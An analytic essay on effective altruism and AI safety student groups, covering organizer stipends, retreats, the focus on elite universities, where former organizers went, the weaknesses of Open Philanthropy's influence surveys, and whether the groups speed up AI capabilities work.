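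In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos had three staff in January and 12 by the time it announced the grant, and Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Kairos plans to pay regional organizers who each look after several groups (Kairos, 2026). The grant also covers SPAR, workshops and a new program for starting organizations, so only part of it will reach student groups. Undergraduates still can't get paid for organizing, since Pathfinder's autumn 2026 terms offer stipends only to graduate students, according to *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026).

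### The case against paying students

Dave Banerjee led Columbia's EA group for a year, then resigned and left the movement. Columbia isn't one of the five universities, but its group ran an introductory course called Arete, as Harvard's and Stanford's do, and Banerjee had talked to organizers at other selective universities. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he called his pay "outrageous." Other students ran their clubs without pay, and he expected the campus newspaper to publish an attack if it learned what he earned. He doubted that the money made organizers work harder, since most of those he knew came from wealthy families. He suggested paying only students who needed it, or cutting the rate to around $15 an hour.

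The leader of CEA's university groups team replied that, as an organizer, they had been able to replace several part-time jobs with paid organizing, which gave them more time for the group. They declined the pay in their last semester, when they no longer needed it. CEA already required organizers to ask for its stipends, and it held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done the work.

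Open Philanthropy's surveys of the organizers it paid support both of them. On average, organizers said pay raised their motivation and hours by an amount Rose described as substantive but not enormous, and a few said they couldn't have organized without it. They were receiving the money, so they probably overstated its benefits a little. They also said that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of stipends, and some organizers avoided mentioning them. Rose decided that students who already had to explain unusual ideas shouldn't have to defend their pay as well.

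Oliver Habryka, who had taught Berkeley's EA course in 2015, thought this was a mistake. He argued that if paying organizers was a cost-effective way to do good, then stopping in order to look frugal wasted money. It was also awkward for organizers to explain, since their club teaches students to accept what cost-effectiveness implies even when it seems strange. Zach Stein-Perlman answered that the argument was circular. A grant that puts off the students it is supposed to attract is less cost-effective for that reason, so Open Philanthropy hadn't abandoned any principle. Stein-Perlman seems right about the logic, though neither of them knew how many students the stipends had put off.

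The strongest practical objection came from organizers who needed the money. One commented on CEA's announcement (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024) that a grant had been the most important thing in getting a new group started, and feared that leading a group would become a privilege of well-off students. Another reader cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs. Paying only students in need, as Banerjee had proposed, would address much of this concern. CEA had found need hard to check, but a commenter suggested using American universities' financial aid decisions as a test.

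### Retreats and the pull toward agreement

Three months after he discovered EA, Banerjee attended a conference and a retreat for longtermist organizers in San Francisco. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference. At the retreat, almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important problem. He went home believing it, but some months later he decided he had been "duped."

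His explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied. Newcomers at a retreat are in a strange place among confident people who know far more than they do. The schedule is full of conversations, so they have no time to look up counterarguments, and they stand out if they disagree openly. By the time they get home, they have adopted the view they meant to check. Banerjee later ran a retreat himself for students from four universities. He felt he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take EA seriously, although he knew that wasn't supposed to be the goal.

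CEA's university groups leader agreed that retreats could be overwhelming and had felt out of place at the first few. But the leader said that students rarely get several days to think about what they want to do with their lives, and that meeting people who have changed careers makes changing careers seem possible. The leader also advised people to keep friends outside EA who would argue with them. A commenter who had worked on rationality workshops said the workshops deliberately used the same intensity, but only to teach methods of thinking. In that commenter's experience, the staff never used it to promote AI safety, even though many were very worried about AI.

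Participants like retreats. The 37 organizers at a CEA retreat in January 2024 gave it 8.9 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. That rating does little to answer Banerjee, who says he also loved the conference at the time. Kairos's experience partly supports his account of how effective these events are. It considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard about AI safety to move into it full time, and it expected to run six of them, with about 30 people each, between June and November 2026. Kairos also reports that more people are making very risky moves into the field, including dropping out of university, which it attributes to a stronger sense of urgency. Some of those students may have judged the risk well, but a student who leaves a degree after an intense few days has more to lose than one who changes an opinion.

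Banerjee made a related complaint about the weekly courses. At the end of one he taught, he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and workshops and didn't follow up with the other three. He argued that when this happens every semester, a group fills up with people who agree about AI, and newcomers who disagree have to explain themselves.

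He admitted that he had probably overestimated how much discussion leaders influenced anyone. The students who stayed may have held similar views when they arrived. A group that pressures students into changing their views has a different fault from one that bores students who don't already agree. To find out which fault a group has, someone would have to ask students their views before and after the course, including those who quit.

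One commenter blamed the way groups measure success. Groups can easily count new AI safety researchers, but it is very hard to count people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. The commenter wanted AI safety to become a separate movement so that EA could remain a place for asking how to do the most good. Others feared that separation would leave each movement with less internal disagreement. Funders have since moved a long way toward separation, and CEA now favors "principles-first" groups that aren't tied to any cause.

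CEA also screens organizers. Its university groups leader said CEA most often turned groups down because their organizers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the arguments. A talk in early 2023, published as *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, warned organizers against excessive zeal. By October 2024, CEA thought groups were "pretty far from that world" and aimed to get 50 or more students through the introductory course at each of its chosen universities (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2024).

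### Elite campuses and donors' priorities

CEA has always been open about preferring famous universities. It chose its earlier "focus" groups mainly by how many influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major donors, their universities had produced. In 2024 it began giving extra help to ten groups, at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Penn, Oxford and Cambridge. Joris Pijpers, who ran the team, was sad that so few people had so much more chance than others to shape the world, but given that they did, he thought CEA should try to reach them.

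The extra help may be working. According to *Joris P's quick takes*, these groups averaged 32 applications to their introductory courses in autumn 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. Two of the groups had received none the year before, which makes the increase look more impressive. CEA's ordinary mentoring reached 189 organizers in 34 countries in 2024, which is a fair reply to the charge of elitism. AI safety funders have a similar preference. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, are looking for students to start groups at top universities that lack one.

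The best-known criticism of the donors came from Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku in July 2023. Her article, republished by the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), described tech philanthropists "recruiting an army of elite college students." She reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars developing talent to fight rogue AI and paid student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, said the movement had "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist mortgage decisions.

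An Open Philanthropy employee answered that the half billion covered eight years of AI spending of every kind. Less than 5% had gone to student groups and courses, or under $25 million. Only someone working full time in an expensive city could get $80,000, and most grants were far smaller. One American organizer's annual budget was about $7,500, including $2,800 for food and $3,000 for a retreat. Responding to Gebru's point, the employee said that biased algorithms and rogue AI both arise partly because it is hard to make AI systems do what their designers intend, so work on one can help with the other.

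The corrections make the spending look less extravagant, but a donor can influence students without spending much. A case at Stanford is some evidence against the crude charge that funding buys agreement. Paul Edwards helped run an initiative there that Open Philanthropy funded, and he still publicly dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. He was more worried that the field's online forums had become a kind of peer review that left universities out.

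The choice of which student clubs to fund is a clearer case of influence. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy accepted applications from groups on pandemics and forecasting as well as AI. After the program closed, Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* directed EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, but listed no equivalent for student clubs about pandemics.

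## Where organizers went, and how much credit the groups deserve

Some former organizers now hold influential jobs in AI safety. It is much harder to tell whether the student groups contributed to this, and most of the evidence comes from the groups' largest funder.

| Field | Name | Student group | Most recent known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Rohin Shah | Ran EA Berkeley | Head of AGI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind |
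| Technical research | Ajeya Cotra | Founded Effective Altruists of Berkeley | Technical staff, METR |
| Technical research | Gabriel Wu | Directed the Harvard AI Safety Team | Technical staff (alignment), OpenAI |
| Technical research | Neel Nanda | Member of Cambridge's EA group | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Technical research | Adam Kaufman | Member of the Harvard AI Safety Team | Technical staff, Redwood Research |
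| Government | Xander Davies | Founded the Harvard AI Safety Team | Red team leader, UK AI Security Institute |
| Policy funding | Trevor Levin | Co-president of Harvard EA | Program officer, Coefficient Giving |
| Policy funding | Catherine Brewer | Helped run Oxford's EA and AI safety groups | Senior program associate, Coefficient Giving |
| Research funding | Max Nadeau | Deputy director of the Harvard AI Safety Team | Associate program officer, Coefficient Giving |
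| Field-building | Dewi Erwan | Ran EA Cambridge's AI safety course | Chief executive, BlueDot Impact |

Davies's red team attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards, then tells the companies so that they can fix them. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, though it pays at most £145,000 to anyone below its senior leaders. He is also working on a doctorate at Oxford, according to his MATS profile, *Xander Davies*.

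Shah ran a second EA group, at the University of Washington, according to his Effective Altruism Forum profile. He was leading Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. Cotra joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in July 2016 (Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra*) and led its technical AI safety program in 2024. She now works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and studies how people might lose control of advanced AI (METR's *Ajeya Cotra*).

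Levin also ran governance programs for the Harvard and MIT safety groups, according to his Forum profile. He then co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and joined the funder in June 2023 to work on grants for US AI policy (Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*).

Three of these ten people work at Coefficient Giving, and Cotra used to. Good organizers know a lot of people in the field, so they are well suited to grantmaking. But when the funder counts successful careers among former organizers, it is partly counting people it hired.

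### How Open Philanthropy measured the groups' influence

Between September and November 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy surveyed people who seemed likely to do especially valuable longtermist work. They invited 242 people and 217 replied, a high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours. Each respondent could keep a $200 payment or give it to charity.

Rose and Zabel listed 34 influences connected with EA, including organizations, books, websites and local groups. For each one, respondents chose how much it had helped or hindered them in doing good. Open Philanthropy turned the answers into "impact points":

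- "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" earned 3, and "helped a lot" earned 10.
- The three matching answers for hindrance earned −1, −3 and −10.
- If someone gave two answers, the points were their average, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together made (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1.

Each influence's share was its total divided by the total for all influences. On this scale, helping one person a lot counts as much as helping ten people slightly.

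Rose and Zabel also calculated weighted results, multiplying each respondent's points by a few advisers' estimate of how much good that person's career would do. Most of these weights were below 100, but a few were much larger, so a handful of people could change the weighted results a lot. Open Philanthropy admitted that the weights were guesses and that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones.

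Of the 217 respondents, 155 had dealt with a local group, and together they named 66 groups. University groups received 64% of the points given to groups, or 76% when weighted. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% when weighted, according to Open Philanthropy. CEA quoted a version of the four-university figures when recruiting full-time organizers for top universities.

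They look less impressive beside another result from Open Philanthropy's research. Bergal and Zabel reported that EA groups of every kind got only 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to EA sources, and that student groups got two thirds to three quarters of that, which is about 4–5% of the total. The four famous universities' groups got about 3% of the total. The two results are compatible because the earlier one divides up only the credit that went to groups.

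Even 6–7% is a respectable share, because no influence on the list got more than 10% and the average was about 3%.

The groups also did better when respondents answered without prompting. Before showing them the list, Rose and Zabel asked them to name the four things in their lives that most increased the good they expected to do. Local EA groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours on the weighted measures from these open questions, but fourth or seventh on the measures from the list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second on the list and 13th or 15th without it. People who see a funder's name on the funder's own survey may be answering whether they like it, so the open answers deserve more trust here. More than half of the things people named in those answers, such as a supportive family, had no clear connection to EA, so the groups deserve only part of the credit.

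### Would they have done it anyway?

The survey mostly covered success stories, as Rose acknowledged in *Introduction & Takeaways*. It missed people who joined a group and lost interest, and anyone a group had put off entirely. Open Philanthropy also mostly chose people who knew EA well or had a friend in it who could ask them to take part. Someone who had come to AI safety through a computer science department and never heard of EA was unlikely to be invited. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how much of the field came through EA, let alone through student groups.

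A fair number of respondents had started or run the groups they credited, and some said that running a group had drawn them further into EA. Only a few students a year can benefit in this way, and a student who founds an EA group is probably quite committed already.

The famous groups also had the advantage of being older. Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had groups well before some other top universities, whose groups started in 2016 or later. Rose thought most of the effects in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. A group founded in 2017 had little time to produce anyone the funder's advisers would know by 2020.

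The students' own ability also matters. Open Philanthropy found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one. Such people have many ways into a research career. Where they studied also explains some of the concentration of credit, because students can usually join only the group on their own campus. But it doesn't explain all of it, since groups at the top 15 universities received about 88% of the unweighted points for university groups, well above the 61% of respondents who had studied there. Many other universities, though, may have had no group to credit.

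MIT's results don't fit well with the idea that the groups deserve most of the credit. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates there, against 8% each for Oxford and Cambridge, which have nearly three times as many undergraduates. An MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one from Oxford or Cambridge. Yet MIT's group can't have received much of the credit, since the 11 top universities other than Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard shared only 12% of the group points. Rose took the unevenness as a sign that groups at places like MIT might have room to do much more. It also suggests that many of the MIT respondents ended up in the survey without the help of a strong group. But there were only about 15 of them, and some may have gone to meetings at nearby Harvard.

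CEA was less careful than Rose about cause and effect. In its recruiting post, it answered doubts about whether organizing builds useful skills by naming five former organizers who were now "scattered all over the EA movement." A commenter who thought organizing was good for people's careers still objected that this didn't show organizing had helped these five, and that an advertisement was a bad place to imply it. CEA agreed that it should have been more careful and planned to reword the passage.

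In the same post, CEA said it thought the movement probably lost several people as good as Stanford's 2015 members when the group there became inactive in 2016, though it added that those people were probably doing exciting things elsewhere. If CEA is right, fewer Stanford students from those years should have gone into AI safety than from the years before and after. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Kuhan Jeyapragasan drifted away from the group in those years and later rebuilt it, so its weakness seems to have delayed his career rather than prevented it.

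The value of these groups depends heavily on whether they create careers or only start them sooner. Brewer guessed that without friends at Oxford who already worried about AI, it would have taken perhaps six months longer to take the subject seriously, which led to a summer research fellowship. At the 20% annual discount rate CEA used to value campus organizers' work, starting the same career six months sooner is worth only about 9% as much as creating a career that wouldn't otherwise exist.

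Other people describe a bigger effect. Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard and joined a weekly dinner about existential risk. Older students later pressed him to apply for training programs, and he thinks he would have been much less likely to apply if they hadn't. Kaufman said that without the Harvard team he would probably have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Nanda found EA online at 14, long before Cambridge, but still expected to go into finance. He credits the friends he made in the group, but also a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships. Coefficient Giving gathered these accounts from people whose work it admired, so they show how a group can change a career but not how often this happens.

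### Newer figures and missing denominators

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and university groups again ranked first. Without prompting, 82 of 329 respondents (25%) put a university group among their four biggest influences, ahead of 80,000 Hours with 66. The 25% isn't directly comparable to the earlier 6–7%, because it counts everyone who named a group, while the earlier figure divided credit among many influences.

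The 2023 survey results have much the same weaknesses. Open Philanthropy found some respondents through field-building organizations, and all respondents knew it was running the survey. Sixty percent named something Open Philanthropy was funding. The answers mainly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when most of the AI safety groups were new or didn't yet exist. Only six people named SERI MATS and five named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, so the survey is weak evidence about the offshoots at their current size.

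The offshoots mostly report attendance. BlueDot counts more than 10,000 students, some of whom already worked in the field. In 2021, CEA thought that top campuses each produced around eight to ten highly engaged people a year, but it didn't adjust for those who would have become engaged anyway. To judge a group from that figure, you would also need to know how many students came to its meetings and what became of those who didn't become highly engaged.

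After three months, nearly all active members of Harvard's safety team were seriously considering careers in AI safety, but this was also the condition for joining, which explains the result. A fairer test would follow everyone who applied to a selective program and compare those who just got in with those who just missed. Programs such as MATS and ERA could do this because they turn away many good applicants, although some of those rejected would find another program, which would make the difference look smaller.

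### Do the groups also speed up AI?

Harvard's organizers worried from the start that students who learned AI might soon transform the world might decide to help build it instead of making it safer. They were also unsure what would happen if the whole campus began paying attention to AGI.

Three of the ten people in the table work for companies that build advanced AI: Shah and Nanda at Google DeepMind, and Wu at OpenAI. All three work on safety, which is somewhat reassuring, but a list of AI safety alumni would be unlikely to include people who joined a company to make its models more powerful.

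MATS has better evidence because it tracks its alumni's careers. One staff member put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs (work on making AI more powerful) at about eight to one. Another reading of MATS's alumni data found three capabilities jobs for every hundred in safety. The ratios probably differ because of which alumni and jobs each person counted, and neither said how many people they counted. On either figure, most MATS alumni with jobs in AI went into safety. But MATS chooses people who want to do safety research, so an open introductory course could easily have a worse ratio.

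Supporters of field-building argue that even a bad ratio could be acceptable, because so few people work on safety. Suppose 10,000 people build AI and 1,000 work on making it safe. A program that adds 500 to each side changes the field's ratio of builders to safety workers from 10:1 to 7:1. But the extra 500 builders might also bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It is hard to say how much sooner, but AI companies now have so much money and so many applicants that a few hundred more graduates probably make less difference than they would have ten years ago.

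Some critics go further and blame the wider movement for the companies themselves, since worries about extinction helped inspire the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, the harm could outweigh everything the movement has done for safety. Defenders reply that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for much of the world's early thinking about AI risk. The student groups bear less responsibility for the companies than the wider movement does, because DeepMind is older than all five groups.

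The groups' funder, Open Philanthropy, once counted jobs at OpenAI among its best results. In its 2020 survey, it weighted responses by how much good it expected each person to do. OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights and to say that working there had increased the good they would do. OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them. Soon after the survey, some OpenAI staff left to form Anthropic. If Open Philanthropy overestimated the good that people would do at OpenAI, the weighted results also gave too much credit to whatever had led them there, including any student groups.
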